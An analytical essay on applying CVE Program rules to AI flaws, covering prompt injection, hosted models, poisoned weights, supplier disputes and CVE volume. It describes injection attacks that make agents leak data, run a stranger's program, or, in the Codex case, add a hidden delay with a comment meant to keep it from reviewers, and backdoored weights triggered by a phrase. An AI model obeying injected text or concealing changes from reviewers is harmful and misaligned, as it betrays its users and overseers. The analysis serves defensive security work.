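The 2016 paper illustrates the distinction with strcpy, a function in the C programming language that copies text without checking whether it will fit. Programmers who use strcpy are expected to check first, so a program that doesn't is at fault and gets its own ID. But if many products are vulnerable because they all correctly follow a flawed protocol, they share one ID.

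The CVE Program does not appear to have published guidance on applying rule 4.2.14 to prompt injection, so the following is only an interpretation of the rule's text. Suppose 100 applications use the same model to read messages from strangers, and researchers have shown that injected text can make each application leak private data.

| Is there a secure way to use the model on untrusted text? | What the rule requires or recommends | CVE IDs |
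|---|---|---|
| Yes | The CNA must assign an ID to each application known to be vulnerable | 100 |
| No | The CNA must assign a single ID | 1 |
| Uncertain | The CNA should assign an ID to each application known to be vulnerable | 100 |

If researchers had demonstrated the attack on only 40 of the applications, the numbers would be 40, 1 and 40. The rule does not require IDs for applications that merely use the same model.

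The most serious situation produces the fewest IDs. If no supplier can use the model securely, all 100 applications share one record, which probably stays open for as long as people use the model. The record would warn people that the model is unsafe for this purpose, but it would be less useful to an application's customers, because they often do not know which model the application uses. It would also be close to the kind of general warning that NVIDIA's second question is meant to exclude. With separate IDs, customers can look up the application they bought, and each supplier can list its own fixed version.

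The model's developer might also decide whether to assign the single ID. Under rule 4.2.16.6, when a supplier that is a CNA learns of a vulnerability in a component it uses, it must notify the component's supplier. If the component's supplier is also a CNA, it gets the first chance to assign the ID.

### Whether a model is a product that others use

This reading assumes that a model is a "product" and that applications use its "functionality". The 2020 rules, which had a nearly identical provision, support this assumption because they treated "product" as a broad term that included standards, protocols and application programming interfaces (APIs). Companies sell access to models through APIs, under names that customers can specify. The current rules leave such definitions to a separate glossary, but rule 4.2.14 does not exclude models.

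The rule can apply even if, as NVIDIA argues, a model that follows injected instructions has no vulnerability of its own, because the component does not need to be defective. In the strcpy example, the function does what programmers expect, and the vulnerability arises from how a program uses it.

Some applications include a copy of the model rather than calling it over a network. Rule 4.2.13, on shared code, might then apply instead. If a CNA treated the weights as the vulnerable code, all 100 applications would have to share one ID, even if there was a secure way to use the model. It would be strange for the number of IDs to depend on where the model runs. A CNA can avoid this by locating the vulnerability in each application's permissions or message handling, which the applications do not share. This is also practical, because those are the parts their suppliers can change.

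### Whether there is a secure way to use one

There is fairly strong evidence that nobody can make the model itself secure. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, or mark which text is data, but the model still only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), so it has no built-in distinction between instructions and data for these methods to enforce.

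David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Developers can fix a conventional confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable", so developers can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. If the remaining risk is too great for a particular system, he says, that system may not be a good use for a language model. OWASP's June report takes a similar view of the cause, according to Help Net Security.

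But under rule 4.2.14, the question is whether there is a secure way to *use* the functionality, and an application can limit what a manipulated model does. David C recommends deterministic safeguards, which are ordinary code that applies the same restriction every time. He endorses a principle from an online discussion that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. For example, the email assistant would have no access to the victim's files while reading a stranger's message.

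Help Net Security describes a less restrictive principle from Meta, the "Agents Rule of Two". Unless a person approves its actions, an agent may have at most two of the following: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The leaders of OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language model applications also favour containment, according to *OWASP's 2026 LLM Top 10*. They advise developers to stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled, and to design the system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled.

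Experiments suggest that this works better than filtering. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard, a filter, on an agent that used the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The tests built on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as banking while exposed to malicious text meant to divert them. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time without a defence, and the filter stopped them all. But the filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that *AutoDojo* generated still succeeded 8.2% of the time with the filter, more often than the fixed attacks had without it.

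The amount of freedom a user gives the agent also affects the risk. On banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, the generated attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the agent to decide what to do, and 13.9% when the user specified the task fully. The samples were small, but the results suggest that a model can be much riskier in one application than in another.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) tested a defence built into the system's design. Its agents act by writing programs, and a compiler checks each program before it runs. When the system marks secret data as classified, the compiler rejects programs that would misuse it. Ten types of prompt injection, including some that imitated system instructions or error messages, all failed to extract secrets from agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5. The agents still completed 99.2% of their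 tasks with Claude and 90.0% with MiniMax. Without the classified marking, security was worse and depended on the model.

That contrast is good evidence that the protection came from the application's design. However, the researchers wrote the tasks and attacks themselves, and they measured security by whether secrets appeared in the agent's output. An attacker may want something other than secrets. In an example from David C, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides text in his CV telling the model to approve him. This attack can succeed even if the model has no access to secrets, because the candidate wants to change the score. Restricting the model's permissions would do little good, and the recruiter would have to check its decisions.

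Benchmarks also have faults. *Indirect Prompt Injections* found that some of AgentDojo's malicious text overwrites information the agent needs. In one task, the injected text replaces the details of a bill the user has asked the agent to pay, so even an agent that ignores the attack can't finish the task. This makes agents look less useful under attack than they are. It doesn't explain the drop in usefulness caused by the filter in *AutoDojo*, because that paper measured the drop without attacks.

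A flaw in a particular product's safeguards is easier to record than a general tendency to obey injected text. Help Net Security cites CVE-2025-59532, a flaw in Codex that let the agent's output redefine the boundary of its sandbox. In CVE-2026-22708, an attacker could tamper with the environment of the coding agent Cursor so that commands on its approved list did something harmful.

On this evidence, a CNA should usually assign separate IDs. A model can be used securely for at least some tasks, and separate IDs are also appropriate for the many others where this is uncertain. A CNA should assign a single ID only if it is confident that no arrangement of permissions, checks and approvals would make the use secure. The CV scorer comes closest to meeting this condition, but even there a supplier could have a person review the decisions.

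The rule does not specify how much usefulness a supplier must give up for security. An email assistant that asks permission for every action is more secure, but customers may not want it. If CNAs ignore the lost usefulness, there is nearly always a "secure way", and suppliers will be at fault for not using it.

### Hosted models that change without notice

Most people use language models as hosted services, which run on the supplier's computers. CVE was slow to accept flaws in these services. In 2016, a flaw did not qualify if only the supplier could fix it, because customers had nothing to install and HSSEDI saw little need for the supplier to communicate with outsiders. By 2020, a CNA could assign an ID to a flaw in its own hosted service if customers or other parties had to act, but not to one in anyone else's.

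The current rules contain neither restriction. If every known product in a record exists only as a hosted service, the CNA must add the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". Microsoft and Google went further in 2024 by issuing no-action CVEs. When the CVE Board discussed this approach in December, members worried that other CNAs would misunderstand their obligations, according to the CVE Program. They suggested explaining it in a blog post or podcast and holding a panel at VulnCon with Microsoft, Google and possibly Amazon.

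The CVE Program's rules do not require a supplier to publish a minor flaw that it has already fixed on its own servers, as long as nobody else has made the flaw public and nobody else needs to assess their own risk from it.

These records remove most of the objection that a silently updated model has no version to patch. Suppose a supplier retrains its hosted model on 10 May because strangers could make it disclose customers' documents. A record could name the model, give the dates when it was vulnerable and carry the hosted-service tag. Customers would have nothing to install, but they could check what the model could access before 10 May.

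The dates are the least reliable part of such a record. Only the supplier knows exactly when it changed the model, and it may send different customers to different versions on the same day. An outside researcher can report when an attack worked and when it stopped working, but not whether the supplier fixed the flaw or the attack merely became less reliable. A later update could also bring the flaw back. CNAs should correct materially wrong information in a record, but they would have to keep testing the model to find such errors.

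### Poisoned weights

Poisoned weights fit a CVE record better than any other flaw in a model. Suppose an attacker gets into a developer's account on a download site and replaces the weights of a popular model with a backdoored version that writes insecure code when its input contains a certain phrase. The record can name the model and identify the file by a fingerprint calculated from its contents. A researcher can reproduce the behaviour by entering the phrase, and users can fix the problem by replacing the file with a clean one.

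Rule 4.1.8 allows CNAs to treat products modified to become malicious as vulnerabilities. Its examples are trojan horses, backdoors and similar supply chain compromises. The word "MAY" leaves the choice entirely to the CNA, which makes this rule weaker than most of the rules on what counts as a vulnerability. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists data and model poisoning among OWASP's categories for 2026, so specialists regard it as a security risk, but this does not oblige a CNA to assign an ID.

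In March 2026, attackers put two backdoored versions of LiteLLM, conventional software that connects AI agent frameworks to language models, on a public site for Python packages. There were nearly 47,000 downloads in the three hours the backdoor was there, Help Net Security reports. People who had installed LiteLLM needed to know which versions were malicious, and users of a poisoned model would need to know the same about the model.

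Rule 4.1.7 excludes "general purpose deliberately malicious code". A model that criminals built and sold for writing malware would presumably be excluded, since it was never a legitimate product that somebody corrupted. The case of postmark-mcp, a tool for connecting agents to other services, is less clear. Its publisher released fifteen clean versions and then added a line of code that stole data. The publisher may have intended this from the start, but users had installed what looked like a legitimate product, and rule 4.1.8 does not require whoever modifies a product to be an outsider.

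The counting rules also partly work for poisoned weights. Identical copies of the file share one ID. If a company trains the poisoned model further, the backdoor may survive in the new weights, and the CNA may have to assign another ID if it can't tell whether it did. If an attacker plants poisoned text on public websites and five developers train on it, each developer has to repair its own model, so separate IDs make more sense.

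Finding the trigger is probably harder than filling in the record. The weights are only numbers, and someone who does not know the phrase may test the model extensively without seeing anything wrong. A CNA could still act on other evidence, such as the developer's confirmation that the published file differs from the one it trained. With a hosted model, outsiders cannot inspect the file and would have to rely on the supplier to discover and disclose the change.

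## Who sets the threat model when supplier and researcher disagree

Whether a flaw qualifies for a CVE ID often depends on what the product was supposed to withstand, and the supplier usually answers that question first. Suppose the supplier of the email assistant replies that customers should connect it only to inboxes that don't accept mail from outsiders. Under that threat model, strangers can't reach the assistant, so there is no vulnerability. The researcher objects that nearly every inbox receives mail from strangers. Under the CVE Program's rules, the supplier has an advantage in this dispute but can't settle it alone.

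### The right of first refusal

Rule 4.2.1 of the CVE Program's *Operational Rules* requires anyone who wants an ID to first approach the CNA with the most appropriate scope, which is often the supplier. If that CNA refuses, the next step depends on whether the flaw is already public and why the CNA refused.

| Is the flaw public? | The CNA's response | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No | There is no vulnerability | The requester must open a dispute |
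| No | There is a vulnerability, but the CNA will not assign an ID | The requester may assign one, if it is a CNA with appropriate scope, or ask a CNA of last resort to do so |
| Yes | The CNA refuses, has announced in advance that it will refuse, or does not reply within 72 hours | A Root must decide whether there is a vulnerability |

The Root must decide for itself whether a public flaw is a vulnerability. If it decides that the flaw is one, it must have another CNA assign the ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. A researcher with an undisclosed flaw has to argue her own case, which gives her a reason to publish early if she is impatient, even though customers may still be exposed.

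The second row of the table is new in version 4.2.0, and it weakens the "bug bars" that some suppliers apply. A supplier that acknowledges a vulnerability but considers it too minor for an ID can no longer force the requester into a dispute. To delay an ID for an undisclosed flaw, the supplier has to deny that the flaw is a vulnerability, and the easiest way to do that is to say that the attack falls outside the product's threat model.

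Version 4.2.0 also requires every CNA to offer a way to request IDs without restrictive terms. If a supplier accepts reports only through a bug bounty that forbids researchers from publishing, it loses its right of first refusal. This matters for AI companies, which handle many reports through bounties. However, a researcher can't simply try one CNA after another, because CNAs should ask whether she has already applied elsewhere and consider the result.

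It is less clear when the 72 hours begin. At a meeting on 7 January 2026, the CVE Board heard that the period is meant to start only after somebody has determined that there is a vulnerability, not when the report arrives. That is hard to reconcile with the rule for public flaws, which treats 72 hours of silence as a refusal. If the period started only once the supplier had decided, a supplier could avoid the deadline by never deciding. Version 4.2.0, released seven months later, didn't resolve this.

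Some AI suppliers don't have the right of first refusal over IDs for flaws in their own products. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and GitLab have assigned IDs to prompt injections or related flaws in theirs, but GitHub assigned the ID for the flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic and OpenAI hold temporary CNA status under the frontier AI pilot, which covers flaws they discover with their models.

If no CNA covers the product, a researcher can ask MITRE for an identifier. MITRE prefers the request to come from the supplier but will accept one from the researcher if the supplier is unwilling or unreachable. The supplier may then have to dispute a record that is already public. MITRE reports that such disputes are more common than disputes before publication. Becoming a CNA therefore gives a supplier a say while it can still keep a record off the list.

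### How a dispute proceeds

Under the first version of the CVE Program's dispute policy (2022), which the program revised in August 2025, the person disputing a decision sends the CNA a written rationale, preferably with evidence such as engineering findings or the product's security policy. The CNA has three business days to acknowledge it and another five to decide. If the CNA wants an extension of more than 15 business days, the other party can take the case to the Root.

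Anyone who disputes the CNA's decision can also appeal to the Root, then to the Top-Level Root, and then to the Council of Roots, which chooses the cases it hears and whose decisions are final. Red Hat, a software company that acts as a Root, lists a CNA's refusal to assign an ID as one of the grounds for complaint in its published appeals process.

Disputes can take much longer than the timetable allows. The maintainers of curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, are a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) and had published 57 vulnerabilities before anyone disputed a refusal to assign an ID. daniel.haxx.se's *a CVE dispute* gives their account. Curl could wrongly accept a website's security certificate if the site's name began with a dot. Such names don't work in the internet's normal naming system, so an attacker would normally need some control over the victim's computer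 first. The maintainers fixed the bug in December 2025 but declined to assign an ID.

The person who had reported the issue took the dispute to MITRE in February 2026. MITRE asked the maintainers for their reasons three times and sided with them on 24 June, 134 days after receiving the dispute. If a Root took this long to decide that a public flaw was a vulnerability, it would miss the 72-hour limit by more than four months.

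The maintainers refused because, in their view, the attack needed so many unlikely conditions that the risk was "lower than LOW", and every curl ID creates work for security teams responsible for some of about thirty billion installations. The summary that MITRE endorsed relies instead on the attacker already needing to be on the victim's machine with privileges. This is the better reason under the CVE rules, because a flaw can be a vulnerability even if the risk is small, but not if exploiting it gives the attacker nothing he didn't already have.

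Suppliers sometimes lose these disputes. In a case that the CVE Board discussed in January 2026, a supplier CNA told another CNA that a reported flaw in the supplier's product was not a vulnerability. The second CNA, acting for the researcher, took the dispute to MITRE and eventually published a record itself. The minutes don't name either CNA or describe the flaw, so the case doesn't establish when a supplier can be overruled. Board members agreed that clearer written reasons would prevent many such disputes. They also complained that CNAs conduct disputes through long email threads, which make a case's status hard to find.

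Once a supplier has confirmed that it won't assign the ID, MITRE handles the request like any other and ranks it among those already pending, so a researcher who wins a dispute gets no priority.

### The disputed tag

If the parties still disagree when a dispute ends, the record can stay on the list with a "disputed" tag and an explanation of the disagreement, which members of the CVE Program must show wherever they display the record. Unlike rejection, the tag does not withdraw the ID. It can be temporary or indefinite, according to *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the Program's podcast, We Speak CVE.

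The "disputed" tag is rare. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, counted 120 disputed records among the roughly 40,500 with a 2025 number, or about 0.3%. CNAs had rejected another 18 after somebody disputed them. He counted 105 disputed and 82 rejected records for 2024, and 126 disputed and 17 rejected for 2023. Of the records in both groups, nearly nine in ten remained published for 2023 and 2025, but little more than half did for 2024. The counts leave out records whose tag somebody later removed, so they may understate how often a disputed record remains published.

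Opinions differ on whether it is useful to leave a dispute open indefinitely. Sampaio (2025), of Red Hat's product security team, argues that disputes "have no nuance", often stay open forever and leave most readers unable to tell how seriously to take the record. He proposes a lower level of identifier for such cases, with CNAs able to move flaws between that level and a full CVE ID. At the CVE Board's October 2025 meeting, some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make final rulings. Others thought it more useful to give both views in the record and let users decide based on how they run the product.

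The second approach suits disagreements about threat models. If the supplier says the product is safe on a private network and the researcher says anyone who can reach it can take it over, both can be right. A customer only needs to know whether her network is private. She would learn less from a final ruling for either party. But the approach works only if she sees the explanation, and she may not if her scanner ignores disputed records.

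### How much weight the supplier's view carries

Under rule 4.1.1, if a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree. The rules have no equivalent for a supplier that determines its product doesn't have one. That supplier has to persuade a CNA or a Root that one of the exclusions applies, and several of these depend on what the supplier has documented or promised.

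Default settings are the hardest case, and the CVE Program concedes that decisions about them may attract more disputes than most. Under rule 4.1.3, CNAs should treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, especially if the settings behave in surprising ways or enable direct exploitation. They are allowed to decide otherwise if the default is consistently well documented and widely known. A default can meet both descriptions, for instance if a product ships without a password and every manual warns about it. The rules then recommend treating the default as a vulnerability but permit the CNA not to.

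Under rule 4.1.3.1, a CNA must make reasonable efforts to understand the default settings, and should consider common use cases and general knowledge as well as the documentation. The supplier's manual is therefore evidence about how people use the product, but other evidence can outweigh it. If most customers connect the email assistant to an ordinary inbox, an instruction in the manual not to do so is a weak defence. The supplier would have a stronger case if it had shipped the assistant with outside mail blocked and a customer had removed the block despite a clear warning, because rule 4.1.3.5 excludes well-documented changes of that kind.

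A supplier's vulnerability disclosure policy may state which reports the company will investigate or pay for, but under rule 3.2.6.4 a CNA's policy must not prevent it from following the CVE rules. If a company announces in advance that it will not assign IDs to a certain type of flaw, public reports of that flaw go straight to a Root.

### A compromised library and Codex

A dispute over OpenAI's Codex was about what the attacker could do before the attack began. Software projects usually rely on libraries written by other people, and NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how a malicious library could rewrite AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that Codex trusts. In NVIDIA's test, a developer asked Codex to change a greeting. Codex added a five-minute delay to the program, along with a comment meant to keep the delay out of the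 summary reviewers would read.

OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised library, according to the AI-generated summary that accompanies NVIDIA's post. This argument is serious because the attacker's code was already running in the developer's build environment, and a library that becomes part of the program could have caused the delay by itself. NVIDIA accepts that the attack requires this access but still calls the finding a vulnerability. The Linux kernel's threat model treats such bugs in much the same way.

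The attacker may still gain something. A change that Codex makes goes into the project's own source code, where it appears to be part of the work the developer requested. It could remain there after somebody discovers and removes the malicious library. A library used only for testing never becomes part of the finished program, but it could also affect that program through Codex. To rebut OpenAI's argument, a researcher would have to demonstrate such a gain. A five-minute delay shows that Codex follows the file's instructions, but not that the attacker could do anything with Codex that he couldn't have done without it.

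OpenAI's reasoning doesn't apply to every attack on such a file. In Novee's attack on Codex, the attacker could at first only open a GitHub issue and had no code running anywhere, so everything he gained came from the injection. A CNA that classified flaws by technique might treat the two reports alike, but the attackers' starting access is a good reason to treat them differently.

### Asking an agent to inspect hostile code

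On 8 July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, published a demonstration of an attack on Claude Code and Codex. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that an attacker could hide instructions in an open-source library and wait for somebody to ask an agent to check the library for security problems. The agent would then run the attacker's program on that person's computer. The attack worked on a standard installation of either tool, without plugins or special configuration files.

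The attack also involves a malicious library, but the victim has not yet decided to trust it. She asked the agent to read the code, quite possibly to find out whether it was safe to run. The attacker gains control of a machine using only text that he expects someone to inspect, so OpenAI's argument about compromised libraries has little force here.

The suppliers would have better arguments. The attack requires a mode in which the agent runs commands it judges safe and asks for approval only for those it considers risky. A user who chooses this mode has given up some protection, and if the mode is off by default and its dangers are well documented, rule 4.1.3.5 weighs against assigning an ID. The agent's judgement is also a form of detection, so the suppliers could invoke rule 4.1.6, as with jailbreaks. Eljan Mahammadli of the security firm Polygraf AI gave this some support when he told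 the magazine that the underlying problem is "not a defect that can be trained away". He blamed a common set-up in which one process combines untrusted text, sensitive data and the power to run commands, with only a classifier to guard it.

But the supplier built that set-up and offers it as a standard feature. The mode replaces a person's approval with the agent's own judgement, which becomes the boundary between the text the agent reads and the machine it runs on. A user can reasonably infer that the agent will not run a stranger's program merely because the stranger's text recommends it. A supplier can also build Mahammadli's remedy into the product by separating the agent's powers and controlling what it can do as it runs. On the published account, the demonstration has a stronger claim to an ID than NVIDIA's. It would probably need two IDs, since Claude Code and Codex are different products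 that their suppliers can fix separately.

Khlaaf and Milanov said their report was outside the scope of both companies' disclosure policies, though they told the companies about it and offered to help verify it. The magazine's article mentions neither a reply from the companies nor a CVE ID. The policies still don't prevent an assignment. The flaw is public, so if the responsible CNA refuses or fails to reply, a Root must decide for itself.

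### Ray and the strictly controlled network

The best-known dispute over a threat model in AI software concerns Ray, an open-source framework that runs users' large computing jobs, such as training a model, across a cluster of machines. By default, Ray did not check who sent a job, according to SecurityWeek's *Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Hundreds of Clusters*. So anyone who could reach a cluster over a network could run code on it.

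The security firm Bishop Fox was among those who reported the flaw in Ray that MITRE published as CVE-2023-48022 on 28 November 2023. Two days later, Ray's developer, Anyscale, responded to this and four other reports in its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It had fixed four of the five, two of them before the records appeared, but it described all five as bugs, not vulnerabilities. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the company said the behaviour behind CVE-2023-48022 was a deliberate design decision.

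Anyscale's reasoning was coherent. Ray is designed to run code that users submit, so the ability to do so is hardly a defect in itself. Anyscale placed the security boundary at the edge of the network and told users in Ray's documentation to run it only in a strictly controlled network. Anyscale's own hosted service, which customers reach over the internet, did require authentication. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), is tagged as disputed and includes the supplier's position that the report is "irrelevant" because of the documented restriction.

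Many users had not followed the documentation. *ShadowRay*, an entry in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' methods, describes a campaign against exposed clusters in education, cryptocurrency, biopharma and other sectors between September 2023 and March 2024. Oligo, the security firm that discovered the campaign, wrote in its own report, also titled *ShadowRay*, that attackers had compromised thousands of publicly exposed servers. SecurityWeek, also citing Oligo, reported hundreds of clusters. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 315 affected hosts on 28 March 2024, according to its *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024). The figures need not conflict, because a cluster contains many machines and Censys counted the hosts visible at the time, but the scale of the first campaign remains uncertain.

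Anyscale kept to its threat model. In *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, it described the affected clusters as misconfigured and released a tool that let users check whether theirs were exposed. In November 2025, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reported that attackers were using the same flaw to take over clusters and turn them into a self-spreading botnet, a network of hijacked machines. According to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*, Oligo now counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of its first discovery. The count covers all servers that attackers could reach, whether or not they had compromised them.

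Ray has since gained optional token authentication, which requires a user to present a secret code. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, notes that the option is available in version 2.52.0 or later. The entry was last changed in December 2025 and still lists the flaw as disputed. Under rule 4.1.3.6, a supplier that changes a default to address a vulnerability in effect concedes that there was one. Anyscale has made no such concession, because it added an option rather than changing the default.

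### What the Ray case shows

The case is strong evidence that a supplier's threat model can be clear, documented and consistent, and still rest on assumptions that don't hold for many of the supplier's users. Supporters of the narrow policy also need not accept the supplier's definition of the attacker. They require a realistic attacker, and anyone on the internet was a realistic attacker of an exposed cluster. A record could include the attacker's way in, the boundary crossed and the remedy, which was to restrict access to the network.

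However, a narrow policy can be worded in a way that denies this flaw an ID. The frontier AI pilot rules out flaws that are exposed only in unsupported installations, and Anyscale did not support running Ray on an open network. A participant who found the flaw today might therefore have to leave it without an ID, despite the attacks. The flaw might still qualify because the attacker doesn't have to be on the internet. Bishop Fox's researcher told Dark Reading that access from a local network was enough (*Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*), so an intruder or a dishonest employee inside the controlled network could also exploit it. Whether such a person counts as untrusted again depends on the threat model.

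The current rules on default settings favour an ID for Ray, because the default allowed direct exploitation. Anyscale could invoke the exception for defaults that are well documented and widely known. The default was documented, but the number of exposed servers suggests that the danger was not widely known, or that many people knew of it and ignored it. This only tests how the current rules work, since the CVE Program does not apply rule changes to records already published.

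The harm done by the disputed tag is harder to judge. Oligo argues that most static scanning tools and many development teams overlooked the flaw because of the dispute, and calls it a "shadow vulnerability". The Record reports that the flaw was missing from several databases. But the first attacks came in September 2023, two months before there was any record to dispute. MITRE had also entered "n/a" for the supplier, product and version in the machine-readable fields, although the description named all three. A scanner that relied on those fields could have missed Ray even without the dispute. CISA added the product and versions separately, with a severity score of 9.8. Its assessment of 29 March 2024 listed only a proof of concept, although Oligo had already reported real attacks.

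Publicity did not solve the problem either. The number of exposed servers grew enormously after the first campaign made the flaw famous. Ray may have become much more popular in the meantime, so the share of careless users may not have risen. Even so, requiring authentication by default would probably have protected more people than removing the tag.

The Ray case cannot show how often suppliers are wrong. It is one of 126 records from 2023 that were still disputed when Beardsley counted them, and it is famous because attackers exploited the flaw. Disputed flaws that attackers never use get less attention. JFrog's *Vulnerability or not a Vulnerability* describes a case in which the maintainer's objection was more persuasive. CVE-2023-42282 concerns a library with functions that check whether an internet address is private or public. The researcher who reported it said the check could go wrong,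 with potentially severe consequences. The maintainer called the security impact "rather dubious" because programs were very unlikely to pass those functions an address supplied by a user.

Both suppliers made claims about how other people used their software, and outsiders could test those claims. Censys only had to scan the internet to test the claim about Ray. Testing the claim about the library would require examining the programs that call it. For a coding agent, a Root would want to know how many people let it run commands without approval and how often they use it on strangers' code, but probably only the supplier has those figures.

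## Whether to filter before or after assigning an identifier

The dispute over Ray would have mattered less if every customer had checked whether strangers could reach their cluster. Supporters of the broad policy want users to make such checks routinely. They want CNAs to assign an ID to every security-relevant weakness, as the Linux kernel team does, and let users apply their own threat models afterwards. Under the narrow policy, the CNA applies a threat model before it assigns an ID, as the frontier AI pilot requires, so users don't have to review the flaws the CNA excludes.

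If a CNA filters first, it may leave an exploitable flaw without an ID, and organisations may then fail to track it. Thousands of people may spend time assessing a published record that matters to hardly anyone if the CNA leaves the filtering to them.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 organisations each spend ten minutes on every record, or about 830 hours per record in total. If only one record in fifty matters, it has to save more than 41,000 hours of work, or prevent equivalent harm, to justify the time spent on all fifty. If software can discard each record for nine organisations in ten, the figure falls to about 4,200 hours. Assigning identifiers broadly is therefore much easier to defend when later filters are accurate and take little effort to use.

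Staff complain about useless records straight away, but they may not notice a missing identifier until somebody attacks the product. Complaints alone will therefore make a policy of assigning identifiers broadly look worse than it is.

Unnecessary IDs may also be creating less work than they used to. CISA abandoned fixed patching deadlines in June 2026, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). Organisations are now supposed to start with flaws that attackers are using and machines that are exposed to the internet, so an ID for an obscure weakness may no longer come with a deadline.

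### A hundred thousand records

CNAs published 48,171 CVE records in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) reports that the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) counted 49,972. So totals vary a little with the counting method.

In February 2026, FIRST forecast a median of 59,427 CVEs for the year, with a 90% confidence interval from 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). Gamblin predicted 70,135 in April, and in June FIRST expected about 66,000 (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026). All these central estimates were far too low. Cornelißen reports in *100.000 CVEs* (2026) that the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 by 13 November and the tracking site CVE.ICU counted 97,664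 the next morning.

Josh Bressers, now at VulnCheck, attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. This is hard to confirm because finders may not mention the tools they used. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reports that VulnCheck found only 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year. Some of the increase also comes from GitHub and VulnCheck adding records for old flaws.

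Very few disclosed vulnerabilities are flaws in AI systems. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that disclosures reached 10,740 in August, and so few records cite the weakness class for prompt injection that ten times as many would barely change the total. The overall volume is therefore a weak argument against a more generous policy for AI flaws, unless CNAs start giving each model an ID for every test it fails.

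The growth does weaken the broad policy in another way, because later filtering relies on data that somebody has to add. For years, the US National Vulnerability Database tried to enrich every CVE record by adding severity scores and lists of affected products. NIST (2026), which runs the database, announced on 15 April that it would now enrich only records that meet certain criteria, aiming for those with the greatest potential for widespread impact. It still lists the others, but as "lowest priority".

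NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and it still fell behind. NIST moved backlogged records published before March 2026 to a "Not Scheduled" category, about 29,000 entries according to NDTV. Users can ask NIST to enrich a particular record, but it will do so only as resources allow.

NIST has in a sense adopted the broad policy's procedure, since it lists everything and then sets priorities. But it sets them by potential impact across the whole economy, and concedes that a low-priority flaw may still seriously affect the systems that have it. A prompt injection in a little-known open-source agent will probably be low priority. The agent's users will then depend on what the CNA wrote in the record, and if the CNA assigns IDs freely and writes brief descriptions, they will have little information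 to filter by.

In September, CISA promised better records in a framework for moving the CVE Program from a "Growth Era" to a "Quality Era" (SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026)). Douglas McKee of the security firm Rapid7 told IT Pro that CISA was admitting the "catalog everything" approach was "buckling under the volume". But another specialist in IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) said the framework will change little in the short term because it suggests measures of quality without deadlines.

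### Fifty-four invented vulnerabilities

In late July 2026, a new GitHub account published 55 security advisories, many of them about SQLite, a database program built into many other products. The security firm JFrog concluded that 54 were entirely fabricated, probably by a language model, and that the other described a real bug but included unverified details. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) presents the evidence on six of the advisories.

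All six advisories claimed that SQLite went on using memory after releasing it, a common and often serious mistake. One cited lines 3,555 and 3,575 of a file that had only 2,706 lines in the version concerned. Another described a fix in version 3.51.3, but the relevant file had not changed since the previous version. Two cited functions that SQLite's developers added only in later versions.

The advisories got onto the CVE list through MITRE's public request form, which does not verify who is submitting. The National Vulnerability Database soon listed some as critical, and CISA agreed. Red Hat at first gave one the maximum score of 10.0. According to Berger, nobody at any stage has to reproduce a bug, so a plausible fake can reach the scanners that companies use.

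In *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, the project's founder writes that SQLite's developers could have exposed the fakes quickly, but MITRE never contacted them (Hipp, 2026). *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026) explains that most CNAs that assign IDs for other people's code work on an "honor system". They often lack the money, software or access to check a report themselves.

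A rule requiring a demonstrated exploit would have stopped these six only if somebody had run the exploits. Each advisory came with code that supposedly triggered the flaw. When JFrog ran it, three of the exploits ran as ordinary database queries and the other three failed because they were malformed. A CNA that only asked for exploit code would have received it and might have been more likely to believe the report.

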